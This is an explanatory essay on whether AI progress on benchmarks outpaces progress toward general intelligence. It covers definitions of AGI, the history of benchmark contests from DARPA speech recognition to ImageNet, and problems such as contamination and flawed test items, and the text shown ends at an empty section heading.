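# Is AI progress fast on narrow benchmarks but slow on general intelligence?

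## What does the claim say, and what is general intelligence?

Critics of artificial intelligence (AI) research often say that it advances quickly on tests, products and investment but makes no progress on the basic questions about general intelligence. The complaint predates chatbots. In a 2017 survey of how researchers evaluate AI, the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo described it as a paradox that the field had become very good at making machines perform tasks that require intelligence in people, even though the machines were not intelligent. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) revisited the paradox and found that it still held.

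The complaint conflates three claims. The *level claim* is that AI systems score well on tests but lack general ability. The *pace claim* is that the systems are gaining general ability, but more slowly than their test scores rise. The *understanding claim* is that researchers build systems faster than they come to understand intelligence.

Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. A system could be far from general intelligence but improving quickly toward it, which would make the level claim true and the pace claim false. Engineers could also build a fully general machine by trial and error, with no theory of why it works, and then only the understanding claim would be true. Each claim also needs different evidence. One good measurement of today's systems could settle the level claim. The pace claim needs at least two measurements of general ability, taken some time apart,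 to compare with the rise in test scores. A machine's score, however high, is not direct evidence for or against the understanding claim.

### Some basic terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare AI systems. The score might be the share of exam questions a system answers correctly, or the share of its programs that run correctly. Chollet explains that benchmarks are appealing because everyone faces the same test, anyone can repeat it, and it costs little to run.

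A narrow system does well on one kind of task but cannot be applied to others. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) points out that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it.

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to answer questions and act. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks predicting text is a much broader task than playing chess, because doing it well takes grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world. In Musser's September 2026 *Scientific American* article, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Agüera y Arcas argues that the first LLMs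 were already general, though barely articulate. A pocket calculator, by contrast, is superhuman but narrow. Breadth and level of performance are separate dimensions, and treating them as one causes a good deal of confusion.

Scaling means improving models by using more computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). In the AI industry, "agent" usually means an LLM inside a harness, which is software that gives the model its task, stores its notes and carries out its actions so that the model can work through many steps. In theoretical work, an agent is anything that receives information and chooses actions, including a person or a chess program.

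General intelligence is the ability to do, or to learn to do, a very wide range of tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with that ability at about human level. Much of the dispute is over the phrase "or to learn to do", and the rest is over "about human level".

The dispute became practical in September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, as he had in March (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*). AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither man's September statement came with a definition, a test or a threshold. An expert quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* doubted that a single test for AGI would ever exist, given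 what "general" means. Musser writes that machines met some older definitions of AGI several years ago, but that by others they still lack essential faculties. The level claim can therefore be true or false of the same model, depending on the definition.

### A formula for general ability

Psychologists have never agreed on a definition of intelligence, even for people. Legg and Hutter condensed some 70 definitions into the statement that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments," which they then expressed mathematically.

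An environment, in their sense, is anything an agent can interact with, such as a game or a puzzle. In each round the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1, and the agent answers with an action. The rewards over a whole run never add up to more than 1. The total that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ is its score there, V(π, μ). Universal intelligence, Υ, is the weighted sum of these scores over every environment that a computer could simulate:

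Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

K(μ) is the complexity of the environment μ, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight. The weights must be unequal because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

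Suppose only two environments exist, a simple one with K = 2 and a complex one with K = 5. Their weights are 2^(−2) = 0.25 and 2^(−5) ≈ 0.031. A specialist that scores 1 in the complex environment and 0 in the simple one gets a total of 0.031. A generalist that scores 0.6 in both gets 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.031 ≈ 0.169, more than five times as much. The generalist would still total more than the specialist if it scored only 0.12 in each.

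By the same arithmetic, an agent that scores 1 in the simple environment and 0 in the complex one gets 0.25, which beats the generalist. The formula rewards competence at simple things first, and breadth mostly as a by-product. Legg and Hutter accept such consequences. They describe a very basic learner that records the reward each action earned after each observation, and nine times in ten picks the action that looks best. It ranks above Deep Blue because almost every environment has some regularity it can exploit, while Deep Blue can only play chess.

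Nobody can calculate the score of a real system, because nobody can calculate K. Proving that a program is the shortest one that produces a given description requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those keep running, and no general procedure can tell which of them will eventually stop. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) gives this problem, known as the halting problem, as the reason the measure is incomputable. Researchers can put an upper limit on K by finding short programs, but in general they cannot know that no shorter one exists. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore treats the formula as a theoretical definition that is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

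The choice of programming language also matters. Legg and Hutter note that switching languages changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, which they expect to be small. But each extra bit halves an environment's weight. If another language gave the complex environment in the example a K of 2 and the simple one a K of 5, the specialist would score 0.25 and beat the generalist.

Under the formula, general ability is a matter of degree, with no special threshold at the human level. Even the table-keeping learner has some by this measure, so saying only that a system "lacks general ability" is incomplete.

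### Efficiency in learning

Chollet objects to any performance score that ignores how the system acquired its skill. Developers can give a system as much skill as they like on a known task by building in knowledge of the task or by training on unlimited data. When a person plays excellent chess, we are right to infer intelligence, because nobody is born knowing chess and the player must have used a general capacity to learn it. The same inference fails for a chess program such as Deep Blue, because any intelligence that went into it was that of its engineers.

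Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising from them. Suppose two learners with the same prior knowledge play an unfamiliar video game. The first reaches 80% of the top score after ten hours, and the second reaches 90% after ten thousand hours. A benchmark that records only final scores would rank the second learner higher, but Chollet's definition ranks the first far higher because it scored nearly as well with a thousandth of the practice.

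His formal version separates the learner from what it produces. In a training phase, the "intelligent system" receives situations from a task, along with feedback, and generates a "skill program", a frozen set of abilities. An evaluation phase then tests the skill program alone on new situations. For example, an algorithm that trains networks to play games is an intelligent system in this sense, and a finished network that plays one game is a skill program it generated.

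LLMs fit this scheme awkwardly. If the finished model is the skill program, the intelligence belongs to the training process, which uses an enormous amount of text. But an LLM can also pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, which looks like acquiring a skill. In that case the model itself is the intelligent system, and everything it absorbed in training counts as prior knowledge, far more than any human brings to a new task. Under either reading, a high score on a familiar kind of problem is weak evidence of intelligence. In Musser's article, Joscha Bach, a veteran of AGI research, similarly argues that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have and would learn better than they do.

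Chollet wanted a test that gives no credit for skill that developers can add through more training data or built-in knowledge. Its tasks should draw only on knowledge that developmental psychologists believe to be innate, such as that objects persist and agents have goals, along with small numbers and basic geometry. He built such a test, called ARC. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra has nearly saturated the third version with one harness but not with another.

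*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, grants that learning efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. Legg and Hutter raised the underlying difficulty in 2007 when they asked whether a young child, who learns fast but can do little, is as intelligent as an adult. Chollet wants his definition to be useful for research and doesn't claim that it is the "one true" definition. Legg and Hutter rate every possible agent on one absolute measure, but Chollet thinks that the human range of tasks is the only one anyone can meaningfully assess.

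Chollet's definition is the most favorable to the level claim, because it discounts most of the evidence people usually cite against the claim.

### Scorecards and typical people

A more practical approach is to list the abilities that people have and test machines on each. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, psychologists' classification of human mental abilities, based on a century of statistical work on which test scores rise and fall together. The list has ten broad abilities, each worth ten points, and a score of 100 counts as AGI.

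| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

These two scores are on the same scale, and they support the level claim but count against the pace claim. GPT-5 scored well short of 100, with zero for storing new memories, but its total was more than double GPT-4's from about two years earlier. A third of the 30-point gain came from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero, so part of the progress came from giving the model new kinds of input. Another 13 points came from reasoning and mathematics. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025), one of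 whom co-authored the paper, judged that ordinary engineering would close most of the remaining gaps, and that memory storage would require a breakthrough but probably not a new paradigm. The project's website lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, which are both well behind the models of late 2026.

The total can mislead, as Hendrycks and colleagues warn, because a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia. They compare a mind to an engine, which is held back by its weakest part. That comparison suggests multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them, but then both models would get zero and the measure would show no progress. They also chose to weight the scores equally, as they acknowledge, and to assume that abilities divide up in machines as they do in people.

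The scorecard is itself a collection of tests, so a critic who distrusts test scores can distrust it too. But anyone who says that general ability lags behind test scores needs some way to measure general ability, and every measure so far has been another set of scores. The pace claim is testable only if critics say in advance which results would count.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, now uses a plainer standard than the 2007 formula. On Google DeepMind: The Podcast, he defined "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of mental task that people ordinarily manage. The Decoder describes this as the lowest level of a scale in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Full AGI would cover the whole range of human thought, including the creation of new scientific theories and symphonies, and superintelligence lies beyond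 that. A system could therefore prove a famous theorem and still not be a minimal AGI, if it failed at something most people do easily. The standard is hard to check because, as Legg said on the Dwarkesh Podcast, it is much easier to build a test for one specific thing than for generality.

Other researchers at DeepMind compare machines with skilled people instead of typical ones. Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?* that they call AGI "competent" if it beats the median skilled person over a wide range of non-physical tasks, and "expert" if it beats nine in ten skilled people. Todd finds the comparison sensible because employers do not hire people at random. Even in the 2025 update of their paper, the researchers rated AI as "emerging", one level below competent.

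### Definitions by economic output

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Ajeya Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence). The definition does not mention intelligence. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes a similar proposal from Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An AI passes his "Economic Turing Test" for a job if it does the work and the employer hires it without learning that it is an AI. When AI can pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by pay, Mann would call it transformative AI, a term he prefers to AGI.

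According to leaked documents that Fletcher and Khan discuss, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on a financial test for AGI: ChatGPT would have to generate $100 billion in profit before anyone could declare that AGI had been achieved. The threshold mattered because their contract denied Microsoft the benefits of any AGI that OpenAI built. Fletcher and Khan observe that a clause like this can give a company a reason to delay the declaration or stay vague about what its models can do.

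Outsiders can check economic definitions, at least in principle, but these definitions measure something other than general ability. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone earned billions without being intelligent. A very capable system might also do little paid work for years while firms reorganise and regulators decide what to allow. The verdict could even depend on whether "most economically valuable work" includes physical labour. The policy writer Dean Ball argued that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 met OpenAI's definition, or was basically AGI, but Cotra disagreed when applying the same definition.

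### Should the term go?

Some researchers would give up the term "general intelligence". Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who for years led AI research at Meta, objects to the word "general". He argues that human intelligence is highly specialised and seems general to us only because the problems we can think of are mostly the ones our minds can handle. Chollet agrees that human intelligence is specialised but keeps the word. He defines general AI as AI whose generality is comparable to that of humans, and he distinguishes this from universality, the ability to solve any problem. LeCun's argument is an objection to universality, so it weakens the case for a measure like Legg and Hutter's, which sums over every computable environment, but has little effect on the case for Legg's minimal AGI.

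*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) argues that models should be evaluated for generality rather than intelligence. It identifies three assumptions behind testing models for intelligence: that a system should do well across many tasks, that some fixed set of tasks can represent all the others, and that a real inner property called intelligence explains success. The paper finds that only the first assumption holds up. It shows that models with higher scores on the ARC tests do not necessarily do better on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. This casts some doubt on using ARC to measure overall quality, but it does not establish which of the two tests is at fault, if either is.

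They propose instead to measure a model's expected performance over a whole distribution of tasks, along with how its success falls off as tasks get harder. They define generality as 1 divided by the spread of a model's successes along a scale of difficulty. A model that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and none beyond it scores about 3.5. A stronger model that solves every task up to difficulty 2 scores only about 1.2, because its successes are more spread out. The score therefore makes sense only alongside a measure of capability. Someone must also choose the distribution of tasks, which again raises the question of which tasks count.

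Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to AGI as a goal in their 2025 position paper, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They argue that the term creates an illusion of consensus among people who want to build quite different machines. The term also lets researchers put off saying what kind of generality they want, and why. The paper recommends setting more goals, making them specific, and involving more people in choosing them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose essay the Berkman Klein Center (2025) summarises, reject AGI as a milestone because they expect the effects of AI to depend on its slow spread through society, so no single threshold would show when to act.

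The usual reply is that a vague target can still be worth pursuing. Helen Toner partly agrees in *The term “AGI” is almost useless at this point*. She calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" and notes that many useful concepts, such as justice and love, are fuzzy too. When AI was far from AGI, the exact definition did not matter, and the term usefully distinguished a broad ambition from the narrow systems of the early 2000s. She argues that the term no longer works now that AI is closer. If machines had improved evenly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimp and then a person, they would have met all the definitions at roughly the same time. But their abilities are jagged, strong in some areas and weak in others, so they may meet some definitions years before others.

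Her point limits the reply without refuting it. Going from Deep Blue to a current LLM is progress under nearly any of these definitions, so we can still make claims about long-run progress despite the vagueness, but not about which systems have reached general intelligence. The claim about pace falls somewhere between, because it requires a scale for measuring general intelligence but not a threshold for reaching it.

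Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, approaches intelligence using the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's method for sharpening everyday concepts. Carnap judged a sharpened definition by whether it was close enough to ordinary usage, exact, simple and fruitful for science, not by whether it was correct. Biologists, for example, improved the everyday notion of a fish by excluding whales. But Carnap found that scholars who disagreed about "probability" were using the word for two concepts, the degree to which evidence supports a statement and how often an event happens in the long run, and that no broader concept covered both. "General intelligence" may likewise refer to two different things, skill across many tasks and efficiency in learning new ones. If so, machines can be gaining quickly on one and slowly on the other, and two people who disagree about the pace of progress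 may both be right.

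## How do benchmarks make AI research move quickly?

Since the late 1980s, AI researchers have organised much of their work around the common task method, in which teams compete on shared data for the best score on a hidden test. These contests produce rapid progress on whatever they score but give researchers little reason to work on anything else, which may explain why critics see fast progress on narrow benchmarks and slow progress on general intelligence.

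### How a contest works

A benchmark's organisers start with a broad problem, such as getting computers to read, and choose a task within it that is narrow enough to score. In MNIST, a benchmark from the 1990s, the task is to identify which digit from 0 to 9 appears in a small image of handwriting. The organisers collect many examples with the right answers and split them into a training set and a test set. Teams use the training set to build their systems. The organisers then run each system on the test set, give it a single score, and publish a ranking.

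Teams must not see the test set while they work, because a system that simply memorised every training example would score perfectly on those and fail on new ones. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out the statistics. The error of a system f on n test examples is

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an example, yᵢ is the right answer, f(xᵢ) is the system's answer, and ℓ is the penalty for a mismatch, usually 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Researchers want to know the error they should expect on fresh examples. R̂ estimates this well if the system was built without the test set, the examples are independent draws from the same source, and there are enough of them. For a system that is right 90% of the time, the standard error of the measured score is about 1 percentage point with 1,000 examples and 0.3 points with 10,000. A half-point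 lead on the smaller test is therefore weak evidence that one system is better.

Strictly, a benchmark result applies only to new examples of the same kind as those in the test. A claim that the system has become good at reading or seeing needs further evidence.

### DARPA and speech recognition

Benchmarking was partly a solution to a funding problem. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, paid for much of early AI research. According to a history DARPA commissioned, quoted in Koch and Peterson's *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), the agency's programme managers often lacked the expertise to assess the work, so they judged researchers' presentations by "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness."

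Speech recognition had an especially bad reputation. John Pierce, a Bell Labs executive whose ALPAC report had already damaged machine translation, wrote in 1969 that speech recognition attracted funders in the same way as "schemes for turning water into gasoline." By the mid-1970s, the US government had stopped funding the field.

Koch and Peterson write that Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget, proposed a competition in 1985, and that his colleague Charles Wayne ran the first contest in 1987. Under Sears's proposal, teams would transcribe recordings they had never heard, the most accurate would win the grant, and everyone would have to share their methods. Mark Liberman, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania who has written about the programme with Wayne, instead credits Wayne with the idea.

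Liberman says no other kind of speech programme could have won funding in the United States at the time. A neutral government agency, now called the National Institute of Standards and Technology, did the scoring, and sponsors could see error rates fall from year to year. Researchers complained at first, and one compared the testing to being back in first grade. But some who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour, and groups without DARPA funding joined in.

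The first contest had two entrants. Carnegie Mellon University sent a system based on hand-written rules about language. BBN Technologies, a research company, sent a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that uses recordings to estimate which sounds are likely to follow one another and how each tends to be pronounced. Theory-minded linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering." The statistical model won narrowly, and the next year, with five more teams competing, it won easily. Koch and Peterson point out that the score was crude, since it didn't measure meaning and gave every word equal weight, but it settled a dispute between two approaches that years of debate had not.

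It is harder to say how much of the later progress came from the contests. Liberman and Wayne also credit strong multiyear funding, growing collections of data and rapidly increasing computing power, according to a summary of their article by AAAI, the main professional society for AI research.

### ImageNet

The habit soon spread beyond DARPA. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, 2021) recounts how a graduate student, David Aha, put a collection of datasets online for anyone to download. Ranking algorithms by their results on held-out data then became the core of applied machine learning.

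ImageNet was the most influential of these contests. It ran from 2010 to 2017 and used about 1.3 million photographs, which paid online workers had sorted into 1,000 categories, including 90 breeds of dog. A system made five guesses for each photograph and got credit if the official label was among them.

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat its rivals on the ImageNet test by about 11 percentage points. The test had roughly 100,000 images, which puts the standard error of any one score below 0.2 points, so luck could not explain the gap. A new idea doesn't explain most of it either, because AlexNet's design, as Koch and Peterson note, was nearly the same as that of LeNet, a network Yann LeCun had built in 1989. But AlexNet had 60 million parameters, compared with about 10,000 in LeNet. Its makers could train a network that large because they used graphics cards, chips designed for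 video games, and because ImageNet had enough images for it to learn from.

The field changed direction almost at once. According to *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others founded a conference in 2013 devoted to deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. The best error rate on ImageNet fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% by 2015.

### Why contests speed up research

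Benchmarks speed up AI research partly because they make systems quick to compare. Comparing two systems takes one run on a test set, while comparing two theories of intelligence can take decades. A funder who doesn't understand a method can still read its score. Outsiders can also win, because they don't need a reputation to top a ranking. For example, Google DeepMind, an AI company, entered a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins that structural biologists have held since 1994, and substantially outperformed every earlier method. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2024, which Freiesleben and Zezulka call the first Nobel for benchmark-driven research.

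In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the statistician David Donoho (2023) attributes AI's pace to "frictionless reproducibility", which requires shared data, shared code that anyone can rerun, and a challenge with a public score. He argues that the process stalls if any of the three is missing. In the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict film ratings, teams had the same data and were scored the same way but generally did not share their code, so others could not build on it. Medical researchers often publish their methods but must keep patients' records private, which rules out a fair comparison. When researchers share data and code but have no score, nothing draws many of them to the same problem. With all three, someone can rerun a rival's experiment within minutes of hearing about it, change one thing and post a better score, and the rival can do the same.

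Donoho argues from long experience and examples, but he does not measure how much each ingredient contributes. Computing power also grew enormously over the same years, by his estimate perhaps 10,000-fold since smartphones arrived, which makes the effect of sharing hard to isolate. GPT-4 and GPT-5 fit his account poorly too. OpenAI did not publish the training data or code for either model, yet GPT-5 scored twice as high as GPT-4 on Hendrycks and colleagues' scorecard. Perhaps sharing matters less once a single company is big enough to run the whole cycle of testing and tweaking itself.

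It is puzzling that benchmarks worked, because thousands of teams adjusting their systems to raise the score on one test should end up fitting that test's quirks. Statisticians therefore recommend locking the test set away, but machine-learning researchers put theirs on the internet and reused them for years. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*.

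His answer is that rankings carry over to new data even though scores do not. Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test in 2019, following the original recipe as closely as they could. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that models did 11% to 14% worse on the new images but stayed in the same order. Other researchers assembled ImageNot, a noisy collection of web images chosen to be as unlike ImageNet as possible. When they trained the leading designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the order was again the same. A benchmark can thus show which of two methods is better even when it overstates how good both are, and that is all researchers need to keep improving.

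Crude labels are good enough for ranking models. When labellers are unreliable, collecting just one label per example is best for this purpose, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Needing fewer labels helps keep benchmarks cheap.

Hardt doubts that rankings of LLMs are as dependable. Nobody outside the companies knows what each model saw in training, and a worse model may rank higher because its training prepared it better for the test. He proposes giving every model the same task-specific training before testing it. Combining results from many tasks into one ranking creates another problem. Suppose a leaderboard orders models by their average rank on three tasks. Model A beats model B on the first two and loses on the third, so A leads with an average of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Now add two weaker models that trail both A and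 B on the first two tasks but come between them on the third. A drops to fourth on that task and its average becomes 2, while B stays at 1.67 and takes the lead, although neither A nor B has changed. Hardt argues that the more varied the tasks are, the more sensitive a combined ranking becomes to irrelevant changes like this one.

### The monoculture argument

Koch and Peterson give the fullest account of what the field lost when it adopted benchmarks, which was a debate among its founders about what they were trying to build. John McCarthy thought that intelligence was logical reasoning, while Marvin Minsky thought that it emerged from many specialised parts working together. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wanted to reproduce the way people solve problems, and Frank Rosenblatt wanted machines that learned as a brain does. DARPA's contests instead asked researchers to build the system that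 made the fewest errors. Errors could be counted, so researchers could make progress without first settling that debate, and they set it aside.

For about 25 years, the arrangement allowed a variety of goals and methods. Researchers valued accuracy most, but they also valued methods that were simple, had mathematical guarantees, or could be explained. Many papers included a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples and so highlighted algorithms that learned from little data. Several families of methods became popular in turn.

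AlexNet's win showed that building bigger networks and training them on more data dependably raised scores. Researchers who needed a record score to publish in a leading venue found it safest to make small improvements to the current record-holder. The large technology companies, which had the computing power, also preferred a sure gain to the risk of trying a new idea. Tables that listed only accuracy largely replaced learning curves. These tables don't show how much data a system needed, which Chollet thinks a measure of intelligence must take into account.

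Koch and Peterson call the result an epistemic monoculture because, like a farm that grows a single crop, it is very productive but has little diversity to fall back on. They base the argument on archives, 45 interviews with researchers, officials and executives, and about 90,000 papers published at 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018. They searched the papers for terms associated with five approaches to AI and estimated how fast researchers were publishing on each. In 2013 the rate for neural networks rose sharply, while the others stayed roughly flat.

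The term "monoculture" overstates what the flat lines show. Researchers kept publishing on the older methods at about the same rate while the field grew. Koch and Peterson reasonably count that as a loss of relevance, but the graph would look the same if newcomers had compared the methods and chosen the best one. The counts also stop in 2018, before LLMs became dominant. The interviews are better evidence about motives. A senior scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computing power was "the path of least resistance", because intellectual breakthroughs are unpredictable, while scaling guarantees some improvement.

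Benchmarks were already in use in the 1990s, but they did not produce a monoculture then. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later statement of the same argument, attributes the narrowing to a symbiosis between benchmarks and large neural networks. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, where the networks excelled, and the networks were so opaque that reviewers found it hard to judge them by anything except benchmarks. On this account, benchmarks narrowed the field only in combination with a method that could use money to raise scores.

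Later papers have mostly built on the critique. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) repeats it in a review of problems with AI evaluation but adds no new data on the decline of other methods. Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis (2025), in *On Tables with Numbers, with Numbers*, accuse computational linguists of obsessing over tables of scores that are irrelevant to knowledge. *Position* (2026) argues that machine learning should value ideas above small gains on a leaderboard. It cites studies where the winning method depended on which test the researchers picked, or where the random settings at the start of training changed results by more than the reported improvement. These findings are compatible with Hardt's stable rankings because an 11-point lead survives a change of test set, while a lead of a fraction of a point often does not.

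Koch and Peterson also predicted that the monoculture would spread, because scientists who adopt deep learning will have to judge it by benchmarks. *From inference to prediction* (2026) supports half of this prediction. Since 2015, the number of papers using deep learning and AI has grown faster than total scientific output in the health, life, physical and social sciences. Papers using linear and logistic regression, older statistical methods that show how much each factor contributes to a result, have stagnated or grown more slowly than their fields. But these counts don't measure whether scientists have also begun to judge their work by leaderboards. Spelda and Stritecky (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Steers the Course of Science*, worry about AI "co-scientist" models that learn from benchmark feedback. As a safeguard, they suggest favoring new benchmarks on which existing results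 poorly predict a model's score.

### Did benchmarks open the field or close it?

Hardt argues that anyone who accepts that progress in AI is real has to accept that benchmarks in some sense worked. He argues this even though he writes "All of this is true" about the usual criticisms of benchmarks, including that they stifle creative research and favor big companies.

In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that there was a lot of stigma around deep learning before 2012, and that only a striking result on ImageNet, a test everyone understood, began to change people's minds. Peer reviewers who thought neural networks were a dead end could reject a paper about them, but they couldn't dispute an 11-point lead. Without ImageNet, the field might have taken many more years to accept deep learning, if it ever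 did. In the 1987 speech contest, a despised statistical method also beat the approach that experts favored.

This is a good reply to the charge that benchmarks only protect established approaches, but it leaves out the years before the upset. Benchmarks don't measure how well an approach will work in twenty years. LeCun had nearly the same design in 1989, but by the early 2000s neural networks had fallen behind because they were hard to train on the computers and datasets of the day. They could do well on a leaderboard only after chips and data had improved. Until then, they depended on a small group of researchers who kept working on them for other reasons, including their resemblance to the brain.

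Competing has also become more expensive. Building AlexNet took some graphics cards and about a year of tuning. A newcomer with a different idea for a general-purpose model now has to beat systems that cost far more to train, and a promising idea tested on a small scale will usually score lower than a mediocre one tested on a large scale.

Donoho believes that deep learning's victory was partly an accident. Citing later work, he says that other designs, which were more mathematically coherent and needed much less computing power, could have matched AlexNet's result. If someone had entered one in 2012, money and talent might have gone to it instead. He means this as praise for the contest system, which he thinks would have produced progress with a different winning method. But if he is right, a single result led a whole field to pursue one of several workable approaches, which is close to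 Koch and Peterson's complaint. Koch and Peterson themselves doubt that the rivals had the same potential, because other methods could not make as much use of graphics cards and large datasets.

### What the mechanism predicts

If contests drive AI research in this way, progress should be fastest on problems that have an easy, trusted way to score results, and researchers will probably neglect questions that have none. But even when a score attracts many researchers, they can't make accurate predictions if the data lack the information they need. In 2017, sociologists ran a contest to predict how the lives of American teenagers would turn out, using interviews with more than 4,200 families over 15 years. Teams submitted 160 models. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that, on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best scored 0.23 for material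 hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for layoffs.

The second half fits the history better. Researchers gave less attention to explanation, mathematical theory and learning from little data once scaling became the surest way to set a record. So the mechanism best supports the claim that researchers build systems faster than they come to understand intelligence. It is much weaker evidence that general ability lags behind test scores. Koch and Peterson write that passing the Turing test took "a market for artificial customer service agents, not a theory of a mind," and despite their criticism, they think the monoculture is bringing the field closer to its founders' dream of general AI.

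If researchers neglect an ability because no benchmark measures it, then a good benchmark for that ability should attract them to it. Chollet tried to do this for efficient learning with ARC.

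## Do high benchmark scores carry over to other tasks?

A model that does well on a benchmark usually does well on new questions of the same kind, although often not quite as well as its score suggests. It is less clear how well it will do on other kinds of tasks. Models that improve on one benchmark tend to improve on others that look unrelated, and this is the best evidence that AI progress is general. Researchers have not established why.

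### How a score can mislead

Contamination means that a model's training data includes test questions or close copies of them. Developers train LLMs on text from across the internet, where people have posted many benchmarks with the answers, so a model may score well from memory.

Contamination is one reason OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that had become a standard measure of coding ability. Each problem is a real bug report or request from an open-source project, and the model passes if its changes satisfy tests it cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a problem from Django, a toolkit for building websites, where the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the problem didn't explicitly specify. While working on it, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such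 a setting around version 4.1. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks.

A developer can also train for a test without using its questions, for example by writing thousands of similar problems or drilling the model in the answer format. Critics call this "benchmaxxing". The model learns something from the practice, but the skill may not extend much beyond the test.

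Some tests contain shortcuts. If the longest option on a multiple-choice test is usually correct, a model can pick it without understanding the question. Shortcuts can go unnoticed for a long time. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce a scientific paper's results by running its code. According to *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), some flaws in the benchmark's tasks were hard to find until agents scored highly, because weaker agents didn't get far enough to exploit the shortcuts or run into the errors.

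Even a clean test may have low construct validity, which is the degree to which it measures what people think it measures. GPQA, for instance, consists of graduate-level science questions, and people often say that a model with a high score can do "PhD-level science". Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, said on its podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that the score shows a model can answer self-contained questions like those in GPQA, but doesn't show how much that would help a working scientist. Safety benchmarks have a similar problem. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* cites evidence that their scores correlate closely with general capability, so a developer could present a more capable model as a safer one.

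Other flaws push scores down. OpenAI had engineers review 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that one of its models often failed, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. Some tests rejected correct fixes for not using a function name that the problem never mentioned. The faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. If models could solve them only by remembering the answers, a model that had not seen the answers could score at most about 84%. The best model had already reached 80.9%, so further gains could then come from remembering answers as easily as from programming better.

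### Rebuilding the tests

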